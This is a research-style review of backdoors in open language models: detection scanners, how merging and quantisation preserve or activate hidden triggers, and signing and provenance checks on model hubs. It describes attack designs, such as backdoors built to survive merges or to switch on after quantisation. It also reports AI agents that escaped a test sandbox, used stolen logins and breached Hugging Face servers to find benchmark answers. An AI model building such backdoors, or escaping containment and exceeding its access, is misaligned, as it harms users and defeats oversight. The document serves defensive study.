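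By this measure, the backdoored model had moved 2.20 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion. These ratios don't give a general threshold, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.028, about four times as much as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter model. The auditor therefore needs a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect, and an attacker can misstate the recipe or withhold the data. Chance may also account for part of these ratios, since there was only one clean model of each size. As Lelle's adapters showed, random differences between training runs can hide the effect of poisoning in a larger model.

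Alignment benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four, covering truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals, and none of the questions contained the trigger. On TruthfulQA, clean fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter base model's score by almost 12 points, and the backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tune. On the test of needless refusals, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones.

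Some attackers will use so much poisoned data that the backdoor sometimes activates without its trigger. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors also produced the upload on more than 2% of ordinary prompts. A checker who watches the model's commands could catch these without knowing the trigger or sampling at a high temperature.

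### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs much less computation in August 2026. They sent the suspect model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then used each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger. The checker needs only the model's answers and a way to recognise harmful ones.

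They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 of these chains on each. The method caught five of the six, although only 23 of the 120 chains (19%) produced harmful output. When they instead sent each prompt ten times without feeding the answers back, only one of the 120 prompt and model pairs produced any.

If each chain has a chance $\pi$ of exposing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of $N$ chains does so is $1 - (1-\pi)^N$. This explains how a scan can catch most models even when $\pi$ is low. But Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 each produced harmful output in only one chain. If $\pi$ is 5% for these models, another 20 chains would miss the backdoor 36% of the time.

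The result for Llama 3.2 is doubtful for another reason. Its clean version produced two false alarms, while the backdoored version produced only one alarm. One false alarm came from an answer that listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The backdoored version's alarm may also have been false, because it too was about surveillance and came from a chain that began with "What is AI?" Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers found that cut-off using the same results.

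The training data also made the test easy, since 80% of the examples were poisoned. A model trained mostly on malicious examples is likely to produce similar output. An attacker who wants people to use the model would need far more ordinary data, and the method might work much less well on that model.

### Trying out possible triggers

A checker who knows which harm to look for can try many phrases, as Lelle did with 21. To test this approach, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals or make the model label harmful prompts as safe. Others make it write negatively, in general or about one person.

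The simplest method inserts about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the harmful behavior. That takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list, and they inserted every token where the trigger had appeared in training. Someone who didn't know the trigger could still find it by trying the whole vocabulary if it were a single token, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion two-token phrases, too many to test this way.

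The researchers also tried to find the trigger with gradients, which never worked. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the token rankings hard to interpret. On a Qwen3-4B model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. On a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

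To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the link between an input and a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on the weights. If $B$ is the strength of the behaviour, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input, they calculate

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}
$$

and take its largest singular value. Planted triggers usually reduced this value to less than 0.80 of its normal level, while most jailbreak strings did not. The study first sets the threshold at 0.70 and then uses 0.80 in its results, so the method needs a test with a threshold fixed in advance.

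The backdoors also changed TruthfulQA scores by up to 10% compared with matched clean models. Backdoors that stop refusals lowered the score, and those that make the model write negatively raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But in tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, clean fine-tuning changed the score by a similar amount, so a checker without a matched clean model couldn't tell whether a backdoor or ordinary fine-tuning had caused the shift.

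### Triggers that are meanings

Some triggers are ideas that a user can express in many ways. In one *ToxScreen* backdoor, various references to Joe Biden switch off the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. A checker could therefore reject the model after discovering that the names of prominent American politicians activate the backdoor, even if it couldn't tell which politician the attacker had chosen.

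Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the idea that triggers a known reply. They looked for a change to the activations that makes the model give that reply to ordinary prompts, then interpreted the change with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features with short descriptions.

The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer any mention of fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Even when they searched with only the words "I won't answer", the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoor and another correctly identified its trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language, from the reply alone.

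The method failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. They could make the model warn about bananas, but none of the top features concerned peanuts. They also tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, to the idea of Mars in an unaltered model. A Mars feature appeared in the top ten, alongside unrelated features, in only one of the three layers they tried. Qin and colleagues have since stopped working on the method.

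### What each method needs

In the table, the percentage after a count of clean models is the highest true false-positive rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost per model | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities, 20 ordinary prompts | 13 minutes on average | 54 of 55 | 1 of 55 (8%) |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files, a test for the expected harm | 510 outputs plus scoring, no published time | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 (21%) |
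| ICLScan | The model's answers, the target behaviour | 10 to 20 queries | 13 of 36 in the later test | Not reported in that test |
| Token ranking | Ability to run the model, the harm, the trigger's position, a list containing the trigger | 3.6 million prompts | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | No rate per model |
| High-temperature sampling | Ability to run the model, the malicious command | 3,000 prompts | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 (78%) |
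| Weight audit | Both sets of weights, the suspect's recipe and clean data | About 30 minutes of training on four graphics cards | Larger drift at both sizes | No threshold |
| Feeding answers back | The model's answers, a way to recognise harm | Up to 200 queries | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 (58%) |
| Working back from the reply | Weights, the exact reply | Not reported | All 3 toy backdoors, not the realistic case | Not tested |

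The detection rates were measured on different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. BAIT caught almost every backdoored model in its makers' test, but as few as 43% of those in one model family in the test by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

Computing time alone wouldn't stop a hub from scanning new uploads. BAIT takes 13 minutes per model, so scanning the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives uploaded each day would take about 44 machine-hours, and two machines like those Shen and colleagues used could keep up. One such machine would need about 82 years to scan all 3.27 million repositories at that speed.

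## What do merging and quantisation do to a backdoor?

People often merge or quantise a model after someone else has checked it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has over 160 merged derivatives on Hugging Face. Either operation can weaken a backdoor, leave it intact, or activate one that was dormant in the earlier model, so a clean result for that model may not hold for the merged or quantised version.

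### The arithmetic of a merge

The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of the same base model. If $W_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $W_i$ for those of parent $i$, the merged weights are

$$
W_{\text{merge}} = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - W_0),
$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share given to parent $i$. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey, describes many ways of choosing the shares. If they add up to 1, the merge is a weighted average of the parents.

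Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in parent A and 0.46 in parent B, so the parents differ from the base by +0.08 and −0.04. An equal merge keeps half of each parent's change, which gives 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52. An equal merge of four parents would keep a quarter of each change.

Some merging methods alter the changes before adding them. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts where parent models change a weight in opposite directions. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

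### Why half the change can keep most of the backdoor

A model's behaviour can flip when a score crosses a threshold. Suppose that, after the trigger, a clean model scores the normal next token 4 points above the attacker's token, and that the backdoor's full weight change raises the attacker's token by 10 points. If the score moves in proportion to the weights, which is roughly true for small changes, and these are the only two options, the probability of the attacker's token is

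$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10\lambda - 4)}} .
$$

| Share of the change kept, $\lambda$ | Lead of the attacker's token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1/3 | −0.67 | 34% |
| 1/4 | −1.5 | 18% |

A program that always picks the most likely token would still write the attacker's token every time at one half, but never at one third.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, saw a similar jump in image models. They isolated a backdoor by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of a backdoored one, then added this difference to the clean model at increasing strength. The attack success rate rose sharply, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

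### Merging as a cure

Arora, He and colleagues (*Here's a Free Lunch*, 2024) were the first to propose removing backdoors by merging models. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned 20% of the training examples so that certain rare words made it answer "negative". They then averaged its weights with those of clean models trained on other collections of reviews.

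| Clean models added | Backdoored model's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One | 1/2 | 78.0–99.5% |
| Two | 1/3 | 22.3–53.8% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13.1% |

A clean model on its own misclassified 8.6% of the inputs containing the trigger, so the backdoor had almost disappeared from the largest merge. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 92.5% to 91.1%.

The method also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Merging a clean model with five models that had different backdoors cut the success rate of the rare-word trigger from almost 100% to 7% and 5%.

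Merging can weaken a backdoor even when none of the models is clean. When Arora and colleagues merged five BERT models with different backdoors, the rare-word trigger worked only 17.3% of the time. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *BackFlush* when they object that merging relies on verified clean models. They also object that it can't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

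The bigger problem is that merging isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. When Arora and colleagues merged one backdoored model, trained for nine passes through its data, with a clean model trained for three, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time, probably because the longer training had moved the backdoored model's weights further. Pawlak and colleagues found that backdoors from separate attacks on image models can strengthen each other, so merging several suspect models could make their backdoors more effective.

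### Parents prepared for merging

An attacker who expects a model to be merged can design a backdoor to survive it. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, one of which had a backdoor. An ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered input before merging and on none afterwards, under all four merging methods they tried. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked on 91.8% to 100% of triggered inputs afterwards. When they merged six models by simply adding the weight changes, it still worked every time.

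The prepared parent also performed its advertised task nearly as well as a clean fine-tune, so a user testing it would have had little reason to reject it. An older attack, designed for adapters of image models, survived merging only when it was made so strong that the parent's own accuracy fell to zero.

Further fine-tuning and pruning of the merged model had no effect on the backdoor's attack success rate. Rewording each input with another language model cut the rate to between 38% and 45%, because the rewording often removed the trigger.

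In Chen and colleagues' test, the parent refused all 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After Chen and colleagues merged it with one or two ordinary fine-tunes, the merged models complied with 86% to 96% of the requests when the trigger was present and at most 17.5% when it was absent. The result held for three base models and three merging methods, although the attacker didn't know which models or method the user would choose.

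BEAT, a detector that looks for triggered inputs, had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.57 on the parent models, close to guessing, but 0.94 to 1.00 on the merged models. Testing a parent's answers can't reveal this kind of backdoor, because the trigger doesn't change them until the model is merged.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of some step $s$:

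$$
\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s).
$$

Quantisation rounds a model's weights. With a step of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantised model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that these full-precision models can behave differently from one another. One of them can pass every test even though its quantised version is harmful.

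Researchers demonstrated a backdoor that quantisation activates, using models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In their tests, the models never swapped friend and enemy at full precision, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantisation. How well the attack survived depended on both the quantisation method and the number of bits.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested three attacks of this kind on four language models. The tampered models complied with at most 15% of harmful requests at full precision, but with 78% to 92% once quantised. The GGUF format is vulnerable too. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested nine of its quantisation types. The largest gaps between the quantised and full-precision models were 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting the attacker's content and 30.1 for refusing harmless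 requests.

In some attacks, quantisation alone triggers the backdoor, so users don't have to type anything special. Others also need a trigger in the input. In one agent test in *AGENTQ* (2026), the target behaviour appeared in all 30 trials when the model was quantised and the trigger was present. It appeared in none of the 30 trials at 16-bit precision, and in none of the 30 without the trigger.

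The person who uploads the harmful file may be innocent. In the scenario Egashira and colleagues describe, the attacker publishes only the full-precision model, and a well-meaning volunteer converts it to GGUF.

An adapter can also be harmless on a full-precision base model but harmful on a quantised one, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes. The attacked adapter's weight statistics stayed close to those of a benign adapter, so a classifier like those tested on poisoned adapters might have little to detect.

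Quantisation doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports tests on models that process both images and text. One backdoor disappeared at 8 bits but still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. In several other models, quantisation removed the backdoor but also left the model unusable.

### Testing the file that people run

The simplest response is to test the exact file that users will download, which would have exposed the behaviour in every experiment by Dardini and colleagues. Their backdoors were easy to catch this way, though, because they needed no trigger in the text and the researchers knew which mistranslations to look for.

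A checker who doesn't know what to look for can run the full-precision and quantised versions on the same inputs and flag any divergence. *AGENTQ* recommends this and says it works best alongside a search for triggers. Without the trigger, the two versions of its backdoored model would mostly behave alike. Rounding also changes some of a clean model's answers, so the checker needs to know how much divergence is normal.

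Seo and colleagues found a possible sign of tampering by giving the full-precision and quantised versions of each matrix the same input and comparing the outputs. The differences were larger in tampered models than in clean ones, and more concentrated in a few directions. They repaired models by restoring the full-precision outputs along those directions. On Qwen2.5 3B, this cut compliance with harmful requests from between 82% and 88% to under 4%. The repair depends on the full-precision model being harmless, so it would also restore a backdoor that is active at both precisions.

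Testing every file takes more work. A scanner like BAIT would need about two hours to test nine quantised versions of one model, at 13 minutes each. An adapter has to be tested on the base model and at the precision that users will combine it with, as the defence in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* does.

Existing detectors may also work less well on quantised files. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that 8-bit quantisation of image classifiers reduced the tested defences' overall detection rate from an already low 20% to 0%, while the backdoors still worked over 99% of the time. This result may not apply to language models, but until someone tests that, a hub would be safer scanning both the unquantised and quantised versions.

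### Recomputing the declared recipe

Simple averaging and rounding involve no chance, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat them. If an uploader declares how a derivative was made, a hub could follow the recipe itself and subtract the result from the uploaded weights:

$$
R = W_{\text{uploaded}} - W_{\text{recomputed}} .
$$

No published work describes a hub that checks merges this way, so the check's usefulness on hubs is an inference from the arithmetic. In the example below, two uploaders each claim to have averaged parent models A and B.

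| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Parent A | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Parent B | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Recomputed average | 0.52 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Honest upload | 0.52 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Its leftover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered upload | 0.52 | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| Its leftover | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The altered upload differs from the base model by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 on the three weights. The uploader made the extra change to the third weight, which looks the least suspicious. Subtracting the recomputed merge from the upload removes the parents' contributions and leaves only the extra change. An auditor could then apply the methods for reading weight differences to what remains, without legitimate fine-tuning obscuring a planted change.

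For a quantised file, the checker can apply the declared rounding to the original weights and compare the results with the whole numbers the file stores. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26, −0.14 and 0.41 become 3, −1 and 4. If the uploaded file contains 3, −1 and 5, the uploader did something other than the declared rounding.

An uploader may name a merged model's parents but leave out their shares. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner can estimate the shares. It first subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect model and the parents, because the parents are so alike (cosine similarity of 0.99 or more) that the estimates would otherwise be mostly noise. It then finds the single parent that best matches the suspect and measures how much of the remaining difference disappears when it allows a mixture of parents.

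Adding another parent removes nearly all of the difference for an exact merge, and about 40% for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards. It removes about 25% even for an ordinary fine-tune that isn't a merge, because another parent always improves the fit a little. The scanner therefore labels a model a merge only when the reduction is at least 30%.

NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, scored 78%. Its maker had used different shares of the two models in different layers, and the scanner's estimates of those shares for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values.

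The scanner samples only about 3% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. That is enough to estimate the shares, and it would usually reveal further fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the matrix. But the sample could miss an edit to a small group of weights, so a hub looking for tampering would have to recompute the whole file.

### What spoils the check

Merging methods with a random step leave a difference even when the uploader is honest. Suppose DARE keeps 60% of the changes and divides each by 0.6. A change of 0.06 then becomes either 0.10 or 0. If the checker doesn't know which changes the uploader kept and expects the average, 0.06, the leftover has a typical size of

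$$
\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.04^2 + 0.4 \times 0.06^2} \approx 0.049,
$$

or about 82% of the original change. A planted change could easily go unnoticed among differences this large.

Bin Adil and Aamir ran into this with Monarch-7B, whose maker used DARE at the same 60% setting. Their estimated shares were nearly right, but allowing a mixture removed only 22% of the difference, so the scanner didn't classify it as a merge. They suggest the leftovers from DARE may be recognisable because they follow the parents' changes weight by weight, while those from later fine-tuning don't. An uploader could also publish the random seed, the number that determines DARE's random choices, which should let a checker repeat them with the same software.

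Software differences can also prevent an exact match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the GGUF files of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt 16-bit file matched the published one bit for bit, but a newer version of the converter produced the same weights with different metadata. A checker should therefore compare the weights instead of a hash of the whole file.

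The quantised file was harder to reproduce. Four honest rebuilds, using two kinds of computer and two builds of the software, gave three different results, and none matched the published file. One cause was a build setting that controls whether the program rounds between a multiplication and an addition. For example, a program that keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gets 0.01 if it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 before subtracting, and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. A tiny difference like this can move a weight to the next quantisation step.

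The other cause was that the uploader's file mixed precisions across its matrices differently from the preset named on the model's page. The file's header records this mix, but GGUF has no field for the build setting. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, model pages record neither the mix nor the build setting.

Uploaders can also remove layers, requantise an already quantised model and choose the precision of individual matrices, according to a copy of the llama.cpp manual hosted by Debian. Another option uses an importance matrix, a file that specifies which weights to preserve most accurately, and a checker would need that file as well.

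A hub could avoid most of these problems by doing the conversion itself. Hugging Face already hosts a tool, GGUF-my-repo, that converts models for users. According to the llama.cpp documentation, the tool updates to the latest version of llama.cpp every six hours, so the hub would have to record which version made each file. It could include this in signed records of origin.

If the hub relies on uploaders' files instead, it has to tolerate the small differences that honest rebuilds produce. That tolerance would also let through equally small planted changes, and nobody has measured whether a working backdoor could fit within it.

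Undeclared parents cause larger leftovers. If an uploader merges three models but names only two, the leftover contains the third model's contribution and can look just like deliberate tampering. The hub could use a lineage test to search for the missing parent, or ask the uploader. Until it finds an explanation, it could label the recipe unconfirmed without accusing anyone.

Even an exact match doesn't make a file safe, because the declared parents may be harmful. Repeating one of Chen and colleagues' simple merges from the same parents should give the same weights, including the backdoor. An honest GGUF conversion of one of Egashira and colleagues' models would also match, for the same reason. A hub that recomputes recipes would still have to test how the finished model behaves.

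## Can signatures and records of origin show that a model is clean?

A hub that recomputes a merge has to know that its copies of the parent models are the files their publishers released. A cryptographic signature can establish this by proving that whoever holds a particular key approved these exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show how the model behaves, so a backdoored model can have a valid signature.

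### Signing and checking a model

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker may need to change only one of them. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing all the files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The signing program calculates a cryptographic hash of every file and lists the results in a manifest $m$. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key $k$:

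$$
m = \bigl((p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\bigr), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m).
$$

Here $p_i$ is the path of file $i$, $f_i$ is its contents, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\sigma$ is the signature. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. To check the model, a user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and verifies the signature with the publisher's public key.

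If an attacker copies a signed model and alters its chat template, the template's hash will no longer match the manifest. The attacker can write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature will no longer verify. The attacker can also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature will be valid, so the check catches the change only if the user knows whose signature to expect.

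Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, ties signatures to accounts so that users don't have to find the right public key. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the service issues a short-lived certificate containing the signer's identity and the name of the provider that confirmed it. The signing program uses a temporary key, and a public log records the signing.

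A user who checks the model later has to enter the expected identity and provider. For IBM's Granite models, these are an IBM e-mail address and IBM's login service. Users should get these details from the publisher's website, because an attacker who copies a model's page can replace the address.

Sigstore has had security flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one that made certificates last forever, so anyone who stole a single login token could keep signing as its owner.

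### What a signature stops

A user who checks that a model's signature comes from the right publisher will notice if someone has swapped a file on a download server or passed off an altered copy as the original. PoisonGPT, the tampered copy of EleutherAI's model, would have failed such a check. But the check only helps if the publisher signed the original and users know that. Otherwise, they have no reason to distrust an unsigned copy.

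Derivatives are harder to protect than base models. Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all change the bytes, so a publisher's signature on a base model doesn't cover its derivatives. If Alibaba signed Qwen3.8-27B, the signature would not cover a stranger's GGUF version. The stranger would have to sign that file, which anyone can do, just as anyone can sign a repackaged Android app.

A stranger's signature still has some use. It links a person's uploads, so if one turns out to be malicious, a hub can look for everything else they signed. A user can also refuse an update signed by someone new. But this wouldn't have helped against Mir2k, who uploaded models with clean templates, replaced the templates days later, and could have put a valid signature on both versions.

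A signature also does not protect against a careless author. Someone who fine-tunes on poisoned data without noticing will sign the backdoored model in good faith.

### Who signs models in 2026

Few publishers have announced that they sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models as "Signed". One is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and its signature confirms that the copy came from NVIDIA. Users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the models, so someone who took over that service could supply a false certificate with a false model. A user who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice.

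IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it still describes signing as experimental in its instructions for checking them. Kaggle, Google's model hub, has prototyped a more convenient system, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Uploaders do nothing extra because the hub signs each model during the upload, using the uploader's account identity. The hub also checks the signature and shows the result on the model's page. Users have to trust the hub to identify uploaders correctly.

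The standard signing tool is still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is labelled "alpha". Google (2025) said it planned to build the tool into hubs' upload systems. Hugging Face has recently tightened control over who can upload. Its *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that developers could publish from an automated workflow without storing a password-like token there, and by November it also listed passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint, face or security key. These measures make accounts harder to steal, but they don't check a model's signature. Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, which might bring Nvidia's practice of signing models to the larger hub.

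### Names and declarations

Without a signature, users depend on the account name and the uploader's declarations, such as the base-model field. In May 2026 Hugging Face added a filter that shows only base models, hiding all fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised versions. The filter probably relies on uploaders' declarations, in which case a derivative with an empty base-model field would appear among the base models.

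Account names are easy to imitate. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter came from an account called Open-OSS. A "Signed" badge alone would not have exposed it, because Open-OSS could have signed its own upload. The page would have to show who signed the model, and users would have to notice that the signer wasn't OpenAI.

A hub can confirm who runs an organisation's account and mark it as verified. This makes lookalike accounts easier to spot, but it doesn't help users judge a hobbyist's fine-tune, and an attacker can still break into a verified account.

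If someone deletes or renames an account and the hub lets another person register the old name, programs that still request models under that name may download the new owner's files. Signatures don't prevent this if the hub signs uploads using only the account name as the identity, because the new owner's signatures will look like the old owner's. A hub can avoid the problem by never reissuing a name, or by adding a permanent account number to the identity.

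A bill of materials is a more detailed declaration. For software, it lists a program's components in a form that other programs can read. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, the AI version covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. The Linux and OWASP software communities are extending their standards to include the AI version. An ordinary model page on Hugging Face is free text, which is hard for a program to use.

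Companies can automatically check a model's bill of materials, the list of what went into it, before running the model. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a computer cluster that does this, and the cluster refused a correctly signed model because of its licence. A company could also refuse any model whose list names an unapproved base model or dataset. But the cluster can only apply rules to what the list contains, and an uploader who poisons a model can leave the poisoned examples out. Signing the list shows who wrote it, which makes a lie easier to trace, but doesn't show that the list is accurate.

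### The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A hub usually publishes a hash for each file, and users can compare it with the hash of their download. This catches a damaged download, but it relies on the hub's records being intact. In July 2026, AI agents showed how far an intruder could get into a hub's systems.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and searched for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the agents found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They also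 forged a token with Hugging Face's own signing material and used it to download a private file. On 13 July, they changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence that the agents altered public models. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own software, which it describes as "verified clean". The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concludes that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

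The agents wanted test answers, though, and had no reason to tamper with models. Someone who wanted to tamper with them could have used the 14 stolen logins to upload altered files to those users' repositories, and the hub would have calculated correct hashes for the altered files. An intruder with deeper access might also replace both a file and its published hash. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the general point that a hash can show that bytes haven't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that they were right at the time.

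A hash is more useful if the user or an outside auditor recorded it before a break-in at the hub and kept it somewhere else. A publisher's signature is better still if the publisher keeps the signing key away from the hub. An intruder could then replace the model but not sign the replacement as the publisher.

A hub that signs on behalf of its users, as in Kaggle's prototype, offers less protection here. An attacker with a stolen login could upload an altered model, and the hub would sign it in the victim's name. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes this weakness in software registries, where a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one. An intruder who controlled the hub's login system might be able to sign as anyone. Sigstore's public log would record the false signatures, but someone would have to monitor the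 log to notice them.

### Records of how a model was made

Some software registries also publish provenance attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. As Nesbitt explains, one common type names the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built the program. The equivalent for a derivative would give the hashes of the base model, training data and training code, along with the settings. Google wants to extend model signing to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof records that programs can read.

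The value of an attestation depends on who makes it. If uploaders train models on their own machines and sign the attestations themselves, these are no more reliable than a bill of materials. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, avoids this problem by building programs from source code on its own machines and signing the results. A hub could do the same for fine-tuning by running the declared training itself and attesting to the files it used. It would then know which data went into the model, but would still have to judge whether the data was harmless.

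Hugging Face's new way of publishing from automated workflows provides less information. It can show which workflow uploaded a model, but the model may have been trained elsewhere. Nesbitt also warns that anyone who takes over such a workflow can publish malicious releases under its identity.

### Checking the training step by step

An auditor can also repeat parts of the training to check whether the declared recipe is true. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. A training step processes one batch of examples and then adjusts the weights. Before the step, the trainer and the auditor have the same weights $W_t$. The trainer carries out the step, then gives the auditor the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch, settings and random seeds.

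The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last part of the model, starting with the matrix that gives every possible next token a score. If $W^{(r)}$ stands for the weights in this part, the auditor accepts the step when

$$
\bigl\lVert W^{(r)}_{\text{auditor}} - W^{(r)}_{\text{trainer}} \bigr\rVert_2 < \epsilon .
$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The auditor chooses the threshold $\epsilon$ by repeating honest steps and measuring how much the results vary.

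For example, suppose a weight is 0.500 and the learning rate is 0.1. The trainer declares a batch of four examples with gradients 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.3, so the auditor calculates a new weight of $0.500 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.470$. But the trainer actually replaced the last example with a poisoned one whose gradient is −1.3, which made the average −0.1 and the new weight 0.510. If honest repeats differ by at most 0.001, the gap of 0.040 shows that the trainer did not run the step as declared.

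The auditor can keep the earlier layers frozen when checking a single step because every gradient in a step is calculated from the old weights, so updating those layers doesn't affect the last part until the next step. By then, the trainer's earlier layers have changed but the auditor's haven't, so the two calculations diverge. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse when the auditor checked several steps at once.

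They tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and two backdoors, one that made the model refuse ordinary requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones. When the auditor checked only the last matrix, poisoning 10% of a batch noticeably increased the distance for three of the models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the poisoned share had to reach 50%, though checking a few more layers made smaller shares detectable. A trainer who secretly ran extra poisoned steps was easier to catch. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as with a single poisoned step.

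These results are distances relative to an honest trainer's, so they don't show how often an auditor would wrongly reject an honest step. The backdoors were also crude. With 25% of the batch poisoned, the refusal trigger worked 69% to 88% of the time, but the models also refused 15% to 46% of requests without it. The other backdoor needed 75% poisoned data to work even moderately well, and by then the trigger made little difference. Llama complied with 59% of harmful requests with the trigger and 57% without it.

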